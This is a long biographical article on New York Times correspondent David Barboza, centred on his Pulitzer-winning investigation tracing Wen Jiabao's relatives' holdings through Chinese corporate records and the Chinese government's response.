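# David Barboza: New York Times Shanghai correspondent and founder of The Wire China

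## Education and business reporting before 2012

David Barboza is an American business journalist who reported from Shanghai for The New York Times from 2004 to 2015. He won the 2013 Pulitzer Prize for International Reporting for tracing at least $2.7 billion in assets to relatives of Wen Jiabao, then China's prime minister, largely by using the Chinese government's files on companies. He later left the Times and co-founded The Wire Digital, a New York company that publishes The Wire China, a weekly digital magazine on China's economy, and runs WireScreen, which sells data on the ownership and connections of Chinese companies.

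### Training and the American business beat

Barboza earned a bachelor's degree in history at Boston University, where he also worked on the student newspaper, and then did graduate work in history at Yale. According to Asia Society's *David Barboza*, an account of a talk in California, he caught the "China bug" in college and had wanted to do investigative reporting since then.

Barboza worked for The New York Times as a freelance writer and research assistant before the paper hired him as a staff writer in 1997, according to the biography in the Pulitzer Prizes' *The New York Times, by David Barboza*. He first covered the stock market. He then spent five years in Chicago as the Midwest business correspondent, according to The Wire China's *David Barboza*.

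These were ordinary business jobs, but they prepared him well for his later reporting. American companies that sell shares to the public must publish a prospectus and regular reports that disclose their large shareholders and their dealings with insiders. Business reporters learn to search these filings for things executives would rather not discuss. Companies that list in Hong Kong, including many from mainland China, must publish similar information.

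The largest story of his Chicago years was Enron, a Houston energy trader that went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron's managers had kept debts off the company's books by moving them into partnerships, some of them run by its own chief financial officer. Barboza was on the Times team that covered the scandal, and according to his biographies the team was a Pulitzer finalist in 2002. That year is probably wrong, because the Pulitzer Prizes list no Enron entry among the 2002 finalists in national, investigative, explanatory, beat or breaking news reporting, or in public service. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page for national reporting in 2003 lists the Times staff for stories that "exposed and explained corruption in corporate America." The entry doesn't mention Enron or Barboza, but the prizes honor the previous year's work and the paper's Enron coverage peaked in 2002, so 2003 is very likely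 the right date.

### The Shanghai beat

In 2004 Barboza learned that the Times had an opening in Shanghai. He has said that if the paper had not sent him to China, he would have quit and gone there on his own to study Chinese. He started in November and was Shanghai bureau chief from 2008 to 2015. Asia Society calls him the paper's longest-serving correspondent in China.

Barboza was based in Shanghai, China's commercial center, and wrote mainly for the Business section about Chinese economic trends and the Fortune 500 companies operating in China. He also wrote often for the Culture section, on art, film, television and dance. Colleagues in Beijing handled most of the political coverage, but a reporter who writes about companies in China soon encounters the government, because officials decide who may enter a market or sell shares. Barboza told an Asia Society audience that he took notes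 at dinners in China, sometimes only in his head, on anything that might become a story.

Barboza's first big story came in December 2004, when IBM agreed to sell its personal computer business to Lenovo, a Chinese manufacturer that few Americans had heard of. He and four colleagues, Andrew Ross Sorkin, Steve Lohr, Gary Rivlin and John Markoff, covered the sale in a group of articles that won a 2005 Gerald Loeb Award, one of the main American prizes for business journalism.

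In 2007, American and Chinese authorities were dealing with a series of scandals over unsafe Chinese goods, and Barboza worked on several of the investigations.

Of these stories, "Toxic Pipeline" involved the most deaths. It reported on how diethylene glycol, an ingredient in antifreeze, had ended up in medicine, according to the Goldsmith Awards' *2008 Awards*. Sellers passed off the cheap, sweet syrup as glycerin, a harmless base for cough and cold remedies that looks similar. The Society of American Business Editors and Writers (SABEW, 2013) credits the series with documenting China's role in supplying the counterfeit, which killed at least 100 people in Panama and may have killed thousands elsewhere. The reporters used shipping records and interviews to trace the Panamanian shipment back from the port of Colón, through trading companies in Barcelona and Beijing, to a factory near the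 Yangtze delta.

Barboza contributed to this work but did not lead it. Institutional Investor's *2008 Gerald Loeb Award Finalists Announced by UCLA Anderson School of Management* (2008) lists four reporters on the Loeb entry: Walt Bogdanich, Jake Hooker, Barboza and Andrew Lehren. Talking Biz News (2008) reported that the entry won the large newspaper category. The Times's 2008 Pulitzer for stories on toxic ingredients in Chinese exports went to Bogdanich and Hooker alone. The Pulitzer Prizes credit those stories with leading to crackdowns by American and Chinese officials.

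Barboza's article "A Chinese Reformer Betrays His Cause, and Pays," published on July 13, 2007, was about Zheng Xiaoyu, the former head of China's food and drug regulator, whom the government had executed three days earlier. Zheng had campaigned for stricter regulation of medicines and then took bribes from the drug companies he supervised. The court put the bribes at roughly $850,000 and found that some of the money had reached him through his wife and son. The article won Barboza one of his two prizes in SABEW's 2007 Best in Business contest. In a small way, it anticipated his later reporting on officials with power over an industry and the families who gained from it, though in Zheng's case the government had already investigated and wanted the result known.

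The Times also ran "Choking on Growth" in 2007, a series on China's environmental crisis that won its team the 2008 Grantham Prize for environmental reporting. One of Barboza's articles for the series, "In China, Farming Fish in Toxic Waters," came from Fuqing, a center of eel and shrimp farming on the southeast coast where sewage, factory waste and farm runoff had polluted the water. Barboza reported that farmers mixed illegal veterinary drugs and pesticides into the feed to keep their stock alive. These left residues in exported seafood, creating a food safety problem for customers abroad.

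### Apple's suppliers

In January 2012, while Barboza was investigating the Wen family, he and Charles Duhigg, a Times reporter in New York, published "In China, Human Costs Are Built Into an iPad." The article examined the factories that made Apple's products. Apple owned hardly any of these factories and bought from suppliers such as Foxconn, a Taiwanese manufacturer with enormous plants in mainland China.

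The article opened with an explosion at Foxconn's plant in Chengdu in May 2011. Polishing aluminum iPad cases had filled the air with fine metal dust, which ignited and killed four people. A Hong Kong advocacy group had published a warning about dust at the plant about two weeks earlier. At another supplier, in eastern China, a poisonous chemical used to clean iPhone screens had injured 137 workers.

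Duhigg and Barboza asked why this kept happening at Apple's suppliers when the company had a code of conduct and sent auditors to check compliance. They noted that Apple's own audits had found violations at more than half of the audited suppliers every year since 2007. Their explanation was largely about money. Former executives and suppliers told them that Apple left its suppliers very thin profits, and that a factory owner who needs to save a little on each unit will save it on labor and safety. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, disputed this portrayal in a message to employees, calling any suggestion that the company did not care about workers in its supply chain false and offensive.

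The article was part of "The iEconomy," a Times series on Apple and the technology industry that won the newspaper's staff the 2013 Pulitzer Prize for Explanatory Reporting. Barboza shared in that prize and won another Pulitzer under his own name the same year.

The biographies list two Loeb Awards, but UCLA Anderson School of Management (2013), which runs the prize, announced a third on June 25, 2013, for Barboza and his colleague Sharon LaFraniere. Accounts differ on whether he won the Nathaniel Nash Award, an internal Times prize commemorating a business reporter who died in a plane crash while on assignment in Croatia, in 2002 or 2008. The Times staff message that Roush (2016) reproduced in *Tabuchi wins Nash Award for biz reporting from NY Times* lists him among past winners without a year. The better date is 2008, which appears in the biography that the Pulitzer Prizes published in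 2013, while he still worked at the paper.

### Wen Jiabao, princelings and hidden shareholders

Wen Jiabao became vice prime minister in 1998 and was prime minister from 2003 until March 2013. The prime minister heads the State Council, China's cabinet, and so supervises the agencies that regulate the economy. Chinese companies needed approval from agencies under Wen to list their shares on a stock exchange, and he could influence investment in industries such as energy and telecommunications. His public image was modest. He spoke of a very poor childhood, and state media called him "Grandpa Wen" and "the People's Premier" because he so regularly visited the scenes of earthquakes and floods. He was also a reformer by the standards of the leadership.

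Chinese people call the children of senior leaders "princelings," a word often applied to other close relatives too. Princelings tend to have expensive foreign degrees, and many work as middlemen or investors, since companies that need licenses or contracts have good reason to want them as partners. Some get shares at preferred prices before a company goes public. Little of this was against the rules in 2012. The Communist Party required top officials to disclose their wealth and that of their immediate families, but no law stopped those relatives from making deals or holding large investments. The Times reported that some Chinese defended the arrangement, arguing that letting leaders' families profit from the boom had kept the elite supporting market reforms.

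Chinese journalists knew the rumors but could not print them. The party's propaganda officials tell editors which subjects to avoid, and the private affairs of top leaders' families are among the most sensitive. In 2007 Taiwanese television reported that Wen's wife had bought a pair of jade earrings for about $275,000 at a Beijing trade show. The trader who was the source later backed away from the claim, so the story may well have been wrong, but mainland censors moved quickly to suppress coverage of it. With foreign media, the government could only block access. In June 2012 it blocked Bloomberg's website after Bloomberg News reported that the extended family of Xi Jinping, who was about to become China's leader, had amassed assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

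Chinese censors could not control what foreign correspondents reported, but the correspondents needed the government's permission to stay. They had to have a press card from the Foreign Ministry and a residence visa that depended on it, and both had to be renewed, usually every year. Officials could end a posting by declining to renew them. In May 2012 Al Jazeera closed its English-language bureau in Beijing after the government refused new credentials to its correspondent, Melissa Chan. The Chinese assistants and translators who worked for foreign bureaus had even less protection, because they could not leave at the end of a posting.

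A reporter in this position could look up companies in China's government registries, which keep a file on every company listing its shareholders and how they have changed over time. Some files include copies of the shareholders' identity cards. Suppose an insurer sells shares to the public and its prospectus names an investment firm as the owner of 3 percent. The prospectus need not list the firm's own shareholders, but the registry's file on the firm will. If those shareholders are two more companies, the reporter pulls their files too, and continues until the shareholders are people. In the Wen family's case, the relatives were as many as five steps away from the operating business. Many Chinese people share the same name, so the identity cards help establish who the shareholders are.

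A further difficulty is that the listed shareholder may be a nominee, a person or company holding shares that really belong to someone else. The two sides may have a private agreement, or just an understanding, neither of which has to appear in the file. A politician's relative can hide shares by putting them in a friend's name, and a businesswoman could, at least in principle, hide her own by putting them in the name of a politician's relative. A reporter can use corporate records to prove whose name is on the shares, but needs other evidence to show who gets the money.

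## Tracing the Wen family's holdings through public records

Barboza first heard talk about the Wen family's money around 2005. At dinners in Shanghai and Beijing, bankers, lawyers and accountants told him that leaders' relatives supposedly got rich because companies let them have shares, which nominees held for them. In *David Barboza Answers Reader Questions on Reporting in China*, an October 2012 Times feature, he recalled that people spoke of the Wens' wealth as fact, but that he could find no reporting with hard evidence for it.

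Barboza went looking for evidence in 2011, while working on "Endangered Dragon," a series about China's state-managed economy. According to Asia Society, he started by drawing a map of the Politburo Standing Committee, the handful of men who run the Communist Party, and their sons and daughters. He wanted to know where the children lived, where they had gone to school, who had paid for it and what jobs they had. He settled on the Wens because the rumors about them were the most persistent, and they were also specific enough to check. Wen's wife, Zhang Beili, supposedly controlled the diamond trade, his son had helped found a large private equity firm, and people said the family secretly owned a stake in a big insurer.

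The insurer was Ping An, a Shenzhen company that had published a prospectus when it went public in Hong Kong in 2004. Primeaux's *David Barboza Exposes the Billions Hidden by China's Prime Minister* reports on a 2014 talk in which Barboza described reading the shareholder list. Alongside Goldman Sachs and HSBC, he found many Chinese companies he had never heard of, and he wondered who owned them. In the ChinaFile interview *‘I Don’t Want to Think About Activating Change’*, Barboza called Ping An his "gateway" and said he was not sure he would have found the family's other assets without it.

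To identify the owners, Barboza requested the companies' files from local bureaus of the State Administration for Industry and Commerce, which ran the registries. A lawyer or consultant could order a file for roughly $100 to $200. When the first requests worked, he paid for the records of dozens of investment partnerships, many of which had similar shareholder lists. He had expected the project to take a month of weekends. Within three months he could see he had a story, but finishing it took more than a year. Many of the companies were shells that constantly changed names and moved, as he explained in Nieman Reports' *The State of Journalism in China*. He ended up with about ten thousand pages, according to the Times's letter nominating him for the Pulitzer.

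He found names in the files, then had to work out how the people were related. He circulated the photographs from identity cards to people who might recognize the faces. According to CSCC's *Reporting from China*, an account of a lecture he gave at the University of Pennsylvania, he also used online databases of citizens' identities and cemetery records. Chinese gravestones often list the dead person's relatives, so a stone in a village cemetery could connect a shareholder with an unfamiliar surname to the Wens. On one visit he confirmed a relative's name and found her kin listed on the same tombstone.

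Outside auditors then checked the Times's sums. They could confirm the arithmetic and the valuations, but not whether the listed shareholders were nominees.

Before publication, Barboza phoned Wen's relatives from Tokyo, partly because he feared he had made a mistake. To his surprise, they did not hang up. Some asked him to soften the article, and the Times removed the names of the youngest relatives, who were children. Most of the family would not comment for publication, but the wife of Wen's son did, saying that everything written about her husband's business dealings had been wrong.

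### The Ping An shares

The best-documented part of the investigation starts with one entry in Ping An's prospectus. An appendix, *Statutory and General Information*, lists the shares that changed hands in the two years before the offering. On December 26, 2002, the state-owned China Ocean Shipping Company (Cosco) transferred 77.7 million Ping An shares to Tianjin Taihong Investment Group. A Cosco subsidiary in Dalian transferred another 2.2 million, for a total of 79.9 million. Late in 2003, Ping An issued one new share for each existing one, which doubled Taihong's holding to 159.8 million shares, or 3.24 percent of the company just before its Hong Kong listing in June 2004.

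Duan Weihong, a businesswoman from Wen's hometown of Tianjin, ran Taihong. She told Barboza that she had paid $65 million for the 159.8 million shares, or about 40 cents each. Two months earlier, HSBC had paid about $1.60 a share, counted the same way, for 10 percent of Ping An. At that price, Taihong's shares would have cost about $256 million, roughly $190 million more than Duan said she paid. But HSBC bought a much larger stake, in newly issued foreign shares, directly from Ping An, and investors sometimes pay extra for a stake that size. Even so, analysts told Barboza that a discount of three-quarters seemed huge and unusual. Cosco did not return his calls.

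The prospectus did not name Taihong's owners. Hong Kong and mainland Chinese rules required companies to identify the people behind a shareholding only if it exceeded 5 percent, and Taihong never held more than 3.2 percent. Barboza found in the registry files that Taihong had nearly three dozen individual shareholders over the decade. Many were relatives of Wen or former colleagues of his wife, and they held their interests through more than a dozen other investment vehicles. He traced ownership through several of these to Wen's mother, Yang Zhiyun, a retired schoolteacher whose holding was worth $120 million in 2007. Lawyers for the family denied that she had ever held it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Wen Jiabao's family says claims of hidden fortune are 'lies'*.

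Ping An listed in Shanghai in 2007, and its share price peaked later that year. At that price, Taihong's original 159.8 million shares would have been worth $3.7 billion, about 57 times what Duan said she had paid, but Taihong had already sold a large part of them. Barboza valued the relatives' part at up to $2.2 billion, counting the shares they had sold between 2004 and 2006 and the late-2007 value of those they still held. Taihong no longer appeared in Ping An's public filings after 2007, and Barboza could not tell whether the relatives had kept any shares.

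### What the $2.7 billion measures

Ping An accounted for most of the $2.7 billion that Barboza traced to the family. The rest came from many smaller businesses. Wen's younger brother controlled about $200 million in assets, including wastewater plants and recycling companies. One of his companies had won more than $30 million in government contracts and subsidies for treating wastewater and medical waste. A diamond company that Zhang had helped build with state money went public in Shanghai in 1999 and netted her family about $8 million. Wen's son sold a technology company to the family of Li Ka-shing, Hong Kong's richest man, for $10 million.

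Barboza's $2.7 billion total covered assets that Wen's relatives had controlled at some point over the previous decade. It included shares they had already sold, and it valued their remaining Ping An shares at a price from five years before the article appeared, close to the highest ever. People often misread the total as the family's net worth, which is what they owned on a given day minus what they owed. Economy's *New York Times Takedown Wen Jiabao and What It Means*, for instance, called it their "total net worth." The family may have had much less than $2.7 billion in October 2012, or more, since Barboza could count only the holdings he had found.

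About 80 percent of the total was in the names of relatives whom the party's disclosure rules did not cover. The rules applied only to an official's spouse and children, not to Wen's mother, brother, brothers-in-law, sister-in-law, daughter-in-law or his son's parents-in-law. Wen could therefore have reported everything the party required and still left out most of what Barboza found.

Barboza found no holdings in Wen's own name. He could not establish whether Wen had intervened for Ping An or had stepped aside from decisions that affected his relatives. He told readers that his reporting "did not find illegality or corruption," although the Pulitzer citation praises him for exposing corruption. The articles support his statement, but he went beyond them in the later ChinaFile interview, where he said that he had found exactly what the Chinese government itself calls illegal and wrong.

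### The other articles in the prize entry

The Pulitzer Prizes republished all four articles that the Times entered. The earliest, which Barboza wrote with Sharon LaFraniere, appeared in May 2012 and surveyed the business careers of princelings. It opened with DreamWorks Animation, which had announced a $330 million venture in Shanghai without mentioning that one of its partners was partly controlled by the son of Jiang Zemin, the former party leader. The son-in-law of another senior leader had helped Merrill Lynch win a role in a state bank's $22 billion stock offering. Barboza and LaFraniere wrote that much of the princelings' income may have been legal, but that outsiders could not tell because officials' disclosures were secret.

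The article on the Wens followed on October 26, and on November 25 Barboza wrote about Ping An again, examining how the company had become so valuable. In 1999 it was close to insolvency. Regulators were ordering financial companies to narrow their business and wanted to split Ping An up. Its chairman, Ma Mingzhe, wrote to Wen, then the vice prime minister responsible for finance, asking for help. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, both shareholders in Ping An, sent Wen a joint letter warning that a breakup would violate China's policy of protecting foreign investment. Barboza also found a record of an afternoon meeting and dinner between Ma and Zhang Beili on June 17, 1999. A former assistant to Ma remembered him coming away excited but did not know what they had discussed.

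In April 2002 regulators let Ping An reorganize as a holding company and keep its insurance, brokerage and trust businesses together, while three big state insurers had to break up. Taihong bought its Ping An shares about eight months later. The timing looks bad for Wen, but several agencies took part in the decision, and Barboza had no document or witness to show that Wen had influenced it.

The last article, published on December 31, was about Dai Xianglong, who ran China's central bank until December 2002 and also had authority over insurers. Dinghe Venture Capital, which Dai's relatives partly controlled, bought Ping An shares from Cosco on the same day and at the same price as Taihong. It paid $55 million for a stake worth $3.1 billion by 2007. A spokeswoman for Dai's son-in-law, Che Feng, denied that he had ever held a stake in Ping An, but the registry files linked him to companies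 behind Dinghe, and he sat on Ping An's board of supervisors from 2006 to 2009. Barboza found no sign that Dai knew about the investment. He had now traced two of the three buyers Cosco sold shares to that day, and both had ties to families of officials who oversaw the insurer.

### Who owned the shares

Duan agreed that the Wen relatives' names were on the Taihong shares but said that the money was hers and that she had received all the returns. She told Barboza that she had wanted to hide the size of her investment and had asked her relatives to find nominees. She said they had picked the prime minister's family by accident and that she learned of it only from the Times. She later told Mingjing, a Chinese-language website in New York, that after 2008 the other shareholders had left Taihong and all the shares had gone into her name. Gregory (2012) described that interview in *New York Times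 Wen Jiabao Story* for The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Communist Party.

Barboza could not rule out a transfer after 2007, when his shareholder records ended. Duan's claim that the relatives were chosen by accident is much harder to believe. Whoever registered the shares needed the relatives' identity numbers and signatures, and would have had to pick several of Wen's in-laws and several of his wife's former colleagues by chance. Duan also changed her account during her interviews, first saying that she did not know anyone in the Wen family and later that she was a family friend and particularly close to Zhang.

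In 2021 Duan's former husband, Desmond Shum, contradicted her in a memoir, *Red Roulette*. Shum, a businessman who grew up in Hong Kong, had been her partner in the Ping An purchase. In *The Missing Mogul*, an excerpt that Barboza's magazine published, Shum (2021) wrote that Duan heard in 2002 that Cosco needed cash and wanted to sell some of its Ping An shares. The Wens were to have two-thirds of the purchase and the couple one-third. The couple and Zhang agreed that Duan's company would hold all the shares, to keep the Wens out of public view. The couple sold their part in 2007. Zhang kept hers, but had the shares moved into the name of Wen's mother because she worried that so much of her family's fortune legally belonged to Duan's company.

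Shum also explained why Duan had said otherwise in 2012. According to *Don't ask, don't tell*, a review of the book (McDonald, 2021), Duan had agreed out of loyalty to say that Zhang's wealth was her own.

Shum's account makes it very likely that most of the shares belonged to the Wens. He took part in the deal, and he had little reason to invent a story in which he helped hide the holdings of a prime minister's family behind his own company. In 2012 he and Duan had both disputed parts of Barboza's reporting. His agreements with Zhang were verbal, so there is no contract to check. He also had reasons to be angry with the party. Duan disappeared from Beijing in September 2017, apparently into detention, and he heard nothing from her until she phoned just before the book came out and asked him to stop it.

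Shum's numbers match the Times's less closely. He gives the purchase price as $36 million, while Duan had said $65 million. Exchange rates explain some of this, because the Times converted at 2012 rates and the yuan had risen by about a third since 2002. At the 2002 rate, Duan's figure comes to roughly $49 million. The gap in the gains is larger, with Shum putting the potential profit on Zhang's shares in 2007 at a little over $600 million and the Times putting it at $2.2 billion. Shum does not explain the difference.

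Shum denies that the price was a favor, saying that two other buyers paid the same. Three companies bought from Cosco that day, according to the prospectus. But one of the others was Dinghe, so the matching price could equally mean that Cosco gave the same discount to two well-connected families. Shum himself wrote that Cosco's chief executive may have thought it useful to be on good terms with the Wens.

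He also believes that Wen knew little about his family's business until very late. He told Barboza in an interview for The Wire China that Wen never came to a meeting to support them and that Zhang could only drop hints to officials. Barboza had cited a 2007 American diplomatic cable in which a Shanghai executive said that Wen knew of his family's activities and was disgusted by them, but was unable or unwilling to stop them. Neither man's account came from Wen, and it remains uncertain what Wen knew.

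### Whether Wen's rivals supplied the documents

Rumors that the story was based on a leak started before it was published. On October 23, 2012, Boxun, an overseas Chinese-language news site, reported that a "conservative faction" in the party had been offering detailed material on Wen's family to Chinese and American media. A Beijing reporter, Dong Fang, then told Voice of America that all the media had received the same information as the Times. Suspicion fell on allies of Bo Xilai, the party chief of Chongqing, whose career had ended that spring in a scandal over the murder of a British businessman. Zhang Beili apparently believed this too, as Shum writes that she told him Barboza had gone to Hong Kong and collected a box of documents from Bo's associates.

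Barboza has always denied it. He told Times readers in 2012 that he had received no leaked documents and had never met anyone who offered him papers on the family's holdings or hinted at having them. In 2021 he called Zhang's story ridiculous and wrote that he had ordered the government's corporate records himself. "I still have all the receipts!" he added. Receipts would prove that he bought the files, but we have only his word that he chose them without a tip.

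The best evidence for a leak is that Boxun described such material two days before the article appeared. But Barboza had been working on the story for a year by then, and the Times had to ask the family and the government for comment before publishing, so word could easily have spread in Beijing. Rivals may also have circulated a file that the Times never used. None of the people Gregory cited named anyone who had given documents to the paper.

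But the records Barboza described do exist. The Taihong purchase is in a prospectus that anyone can read, and the registry files were open to anyone who paid. Michael Forsythe, a Times reporter who has investigated other leaders' families, told Schneider, in *Red Roulette*, that rumors of a faction handing over documents follow every story of this kind and that the Wens had not hidden their wealth very well. Forsythe has faced the same accusation and is not neutral, but he knows the records. Barboza very likely found the family's holdings the way he says he did.

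The November article on Ping An's lobbying drew on the company's internal letters, memos and meeting transcripts, which no public registry would hold. Someone must have given Barboza copies or let him read them. The Times did not say who, but former Ping An executives confirmed the contents, and the witnesses the newspaper named had worked for the company.

In Carnegie Council's *Media Engagement in China* (2022), Barboza also described people leaving material at his office door or trying to hand him a computer disk, which he was afraid to accept. He did not say when this happened or what the material was about, so the account does not show that anyone offered him papers on the Wens.

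## Publication, the government's response and the Pulitzer Prize

The Times had a lot to lose in China in 2012. In late June it opened a Chinese-language website, aimed mostly at readers on the mainland, and traffic in the first months far exceeded expectations. Barboza was well into his reporting on the Wen family by then, and officials had begun to suspect what he was looking for.

Chinese officials put pressure on Barboza's assistants. Chinese citizens are not allowed to write for foreign news organizations, so they work there as translators and researchers. According to CSCC, officials questioned Barboza's translators every week about what he was working on. He told the translators only what they needed to know and said they could drop the project whenever they felt in danger, but none of them did.

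Most of the detail about threats to Barboza himself comes from the Times's Pulitzer nomination letter, which the Pulitzer Prizes published. Officials threatened him with "war" and expulsion, callers made veiled threats, and state security officers visited him. The Times temporarily moved him to Japan for his safety. When he asked for official comment on the Wens, officials demanded that he return to Beijing, and he went only after getting a guarantee of safe passage. In New York, Chinese representatives met the paper's publisher and executive editor and insisted that they kill the article. The Times wrote the letter to win a prize, so it had reason to emphasize the danger. Barboza gave a milder account at the University of Pennsylvania, in which officials pleaded as much as they threatened, but he also said they tried hard to stop publication.

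### The block and the early readership

The Times posted the article in English on Friday, October 26, 2012, and in Chinese three hours later. The government had blocked both of the paper's websites by the time the Chinese version went up. Bradsher (2012), in *China Blocks and Criticizes Investigation Into Premier*, described quick censorship of social media as well. Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, deleted an unofficial account with nearly 60,000 followers that had promoted the Times's culture coverage. Censors removed posts that alluded to the article even indirectly and blocked the term "$2.7 billion," so users wrote "2.7b" instead.

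Hong Lei, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that the article "smears China and has ulterior motives" and that the block was "in accordance with laws and rules."

The block did not work completely. About 85 percent of the Chinese-language site's users were normally in mainland China, so traffic should have collapsed if all of them had lost access. Page views and unique users fell by only a third from the previous Friday. The Wen article drew nearly a third of the page views, and the home page another third. The Times took the figures as a sign that many readers were using virtual private networks, which get around the censors by routing traffic through servers abroad. That is probably right, but the figures cover a single day, and some of the traffic may have come from Chinese readers in Hong Kong and overseas who visited the site just for this story.

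The Times also suffered a long and sophisticated cyberattack. According to its nomination letter, American experts traced the attack to the People's Liberation Army, and the intruders were looking for emails or other data that would reveal Barboza's sources on the Wen family. The letter doesn't name the experts or explain how they traced the attack. The registry files involved no confidential source, but several bankers, executives and former colleagues of the Wens had talked to Barboza on condition of anonymity, and one said he feared retaliation.

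### The Wen family's reply

Late on Saturday, October 27, two Beijing lawyers issued a statement for Wen's family. The South China Morning Post, which obtained it first, said it was the first time a Chinese leader had issued a rebuttal of a foreign news report. The lawyers said the "so-called 'hidden riches'" did not exist, that Wen had never played any part in his relatives' business, and that the family reserved the right to hold the Times legally responsible.

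The lawyers denied less than their statement seemed to. Bradsher (2012), in *Chinese Premier's Family Disputes Article on Riches*, pointed out that they did not address the $2.7 billion calculation and conceded that some relatives were in business. They said these relatives "do not hold shares of any companies." Even if that was true in October 2012, it would not contradict the article, which also counted past holdings. The only finding the lawyers directly denied was that Wen's mother had held Ping An shares. They said she had never had any income or property beyond her salary and pension. But the Times had a registration record with a copy of her identity card and a signature in her name. These documents don't prove that she knew about the shares, but they make it hard to argue that the shares were never in her name.

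Wen then asked the Politburo Standing Committee in a letter to investigate his own family, and the committee agreed, according to the South China Morning Post's *Premier Wen Jiabao calls for party probe into claims*, which relied on unnamed sources. Conservative party elders who disliked his politics were pressing him to explain the Ping An shares. They also doubted Duan Weihong's story, asking how she could have got the relatives' identity numbers and signatures without the family's consent. Overseas Chinese websites reported that Wen wanted to use the occasion to push through a "sunshine law" requiring senior leaders to declare their families' assets publicly. He Weifang, a law professor at Peking University, doubted that an internal inquiry into a sitting leader could be credible, or that colleagues with hidden wealth of their own would let Wen publish his.

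Wen was still defending himself in January 2014, ten months after he left office. Radio Free Asia's *Ex-Chinese Premier's Letter 'Sidesteps' Reports of Family Wealth* describes a letter he sent to a Hong Kong newspaper columnist, saying he had never taken part in a transaction that abused his power for personal gain. Barboza had not reported any such abuse by Wen, and the letter left the questions about his relatives unresolved.

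### The prizes and the article's effect

In April 2013 Barboza won the Pulitzer Prize for International Reporting, which carried $10,000. The citation praised his "striking exposure of corruption at high levels of the Chinese government" and called the articles "well documented work published in the face of heavy pressure" from Chinese officials. The finalists were Richard Marosi, for articles on Mexican immigrants whom the United States had deported, and a news staff covering the civil war in Syria. Barboza's reporting on leaders' families also won a George Polk Award and a 2013 Loeb Award, which he shared with Sharon LaFraniere.

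The nomination letter claims that officials emailed the first article to one another, that the Politburo discussed it at meetings, and that some party insiders believed it had led to more calls for officials to disclose their assets. It also states as fact that Wen requested an inquiry. The letter names none of the officials. Some of this is plausible, since a report on the prime minister's family two weeks before a party congress would interest people in government, but no outsider could check it.

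People outside the Times saw a more limited effect. A GlobalPost report from early November 2012, carried by The World, said that most ordinary Chinese had not heard of the article and that many who had heard of it shrugged it off because they already assumed officials were corrupt. Even Chinese-language newspapers abroad mostly suspected the Times of bias or of serving a conservative faction. GlobalPost did find some effect among the elite. On November 1, the deputy editor of a party publication wrote in the magazine Caijing that officials should declare their families' assets.

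Elizabeth Economy, an American scholar of Chinese politics, assessed the article within days of publication, before its effects could be measured. She thought it increased the pressure on the new leadership for real political change, but also damaged Wen, whom she considered the only leader arguing for political reform, and might hurt two younger reformers, Li Yuanchao and Wang Yang. Neither man was on the new Standing Committee the party announced that November, but there is no evidence that the article was the reason.

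Beijing began restricting access to some company files in 2012, before the article appeared, but Barboza found that Tianjin, Shanghai, Shenzhen and other cities still released them. He told ChinaFile that the authorities later placed new restrictions on corporate records, watched Western reporters more closely and threatened their assistants. He gave this as one reason few similar investigations had followed.

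### Staying on, and the harassment in 2015

Barboza went back to Shanghai and reported there for three more years. He had expected abuse from readers, because a few earlier stories about Tibet had brought hate mail, but he received no hostile emails about the Wens. The police followed him more often, monitored his home and questioned his driver. Officials kept interrogating his translators about where he had been and whom he had met. The authorities did little to him directly, and he has guessed that they did not want to draw more attention to the story.

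The government punished the paper instead. In 2013 officials threatened to expel all Times employees, and for about three years after the article they refused to let the paper bring in new correspondents. One was Austin Ramzy, who had joined the Times from Time magazine. According to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *New York Times Correspondent Leaves China in Latest Setback for Foreign Journalists* (2014), the authorities declined to issue him press credentials in January 2014. The Foreign Ministry said Ramzy had broken the rules by failing to change his visa status.

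The freeze also made it harder for correspondents already in China to leave. The Times normally rotates its foreign reporters every four or five years, but it could not count on being able to replace anyone who left China. "We're a little bit hostages," Joseph Kahn, then the paper's international editor, said in 2014 (reprinted in Poynter, 2015).

Things got worse for Barboza in 2015. Officers stopped him at airports, questioned him and searched his belongings. Police pulled over his car several times and came to his home at night, once around midnight with a search warrant. They also harassed his wife, a Chinese citizen with no foreign passport to protect her. The officers told him it was all routine. Barboza thought they were pretending to be about to arrest him to scare him into leaving the country.

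Barboza left China in 2015, and accounts of why differ. In the January 2016 ChinaFile interview, he said the harassment was not the reason. He said he had meant to leave every year since 2012 but had stayed because the Times could not replace him. He and his wife had decided well before the trouble started that 2015 would be their last year, and he had told the paper he would go once it got a visa for someone else. According to Asia Society's report of his talk in California, he started receiving death threats in 2015, and these "cemented his decision to leave China."

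The two accounts could both be true, since Barboza could have planned to leave and then become surer of his decision. "Cemented" is also the event writer's word, while in the interview Barboza was speaking for himself. He may have preferred not to credit the police with driving him out, but the timing supports his account. By early November 2015, China had let Chris Buckley, who had left in 2012, and Javier Hernandez, who was new, take up posts in Beijing for the Times. Barboza's move was very probably planned. It is less clear how the death threats fit in, because he did not mention them to ChinaFile and the Asia Society report does not say who made them.

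### The Times in China since 2015

China was still blocking the Times's website on the mainland in February 2017, according to Harvard University's introduction to a podcast with Barboza. There have been no reports since then that China has lifted the block.

Access to journalist visas improved for a few years and then got much worse. In the first half of 2020, during a dispute between Washington and Beijing over each other's journalists, China expelled at least 18 foreign journalists working for the Times, The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post. A 2022 deal let in nine American reporters in exchange for nine Chinese ones. American news organizations have received no new long-term journalist visas since then, according to a May 2026 report in Barboza's magazine, The Wire China.

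In 2025 the Times had two correspondents in China. In February 2026 the Chinese government expelled one of them, Vivian Wang, after Taiwan's president gave a recorded interview for a Times conference in which she had no role. Two people familiar with the case told The Wire China that the interview was probably a pretext, and the Times reported that officials had complained about Wang's coverage for months. On May 29 the United States revoked the visa of a reporter for Xinhua, China's state news agency, according to the Associated Press's *US and China trade journalist expulsions days after Trump visits Xi* (2026). In July the Trump administration cut visas for Chinese journalists to 90 days. A Foreign Ministry spokesman replied that China "reserves the right to take reciprocal countermeasures," according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to protect lawful rights, interests of Chinese journalists*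 (2026). None of these reports connects the 2026 dispute to the Wen article.

Expulsions may change coverage less than one would expect. *Does Expelling Foreign Journalists Change News Coverage of China?*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, summarizes an analysis of more than 32,000 news stories from before and after the 2020 expulsions. The analysis found no significant change in the number of stories, their tone or the diversity of their sources. However, it would not detect investigations that never began because no reporter was there to start them.

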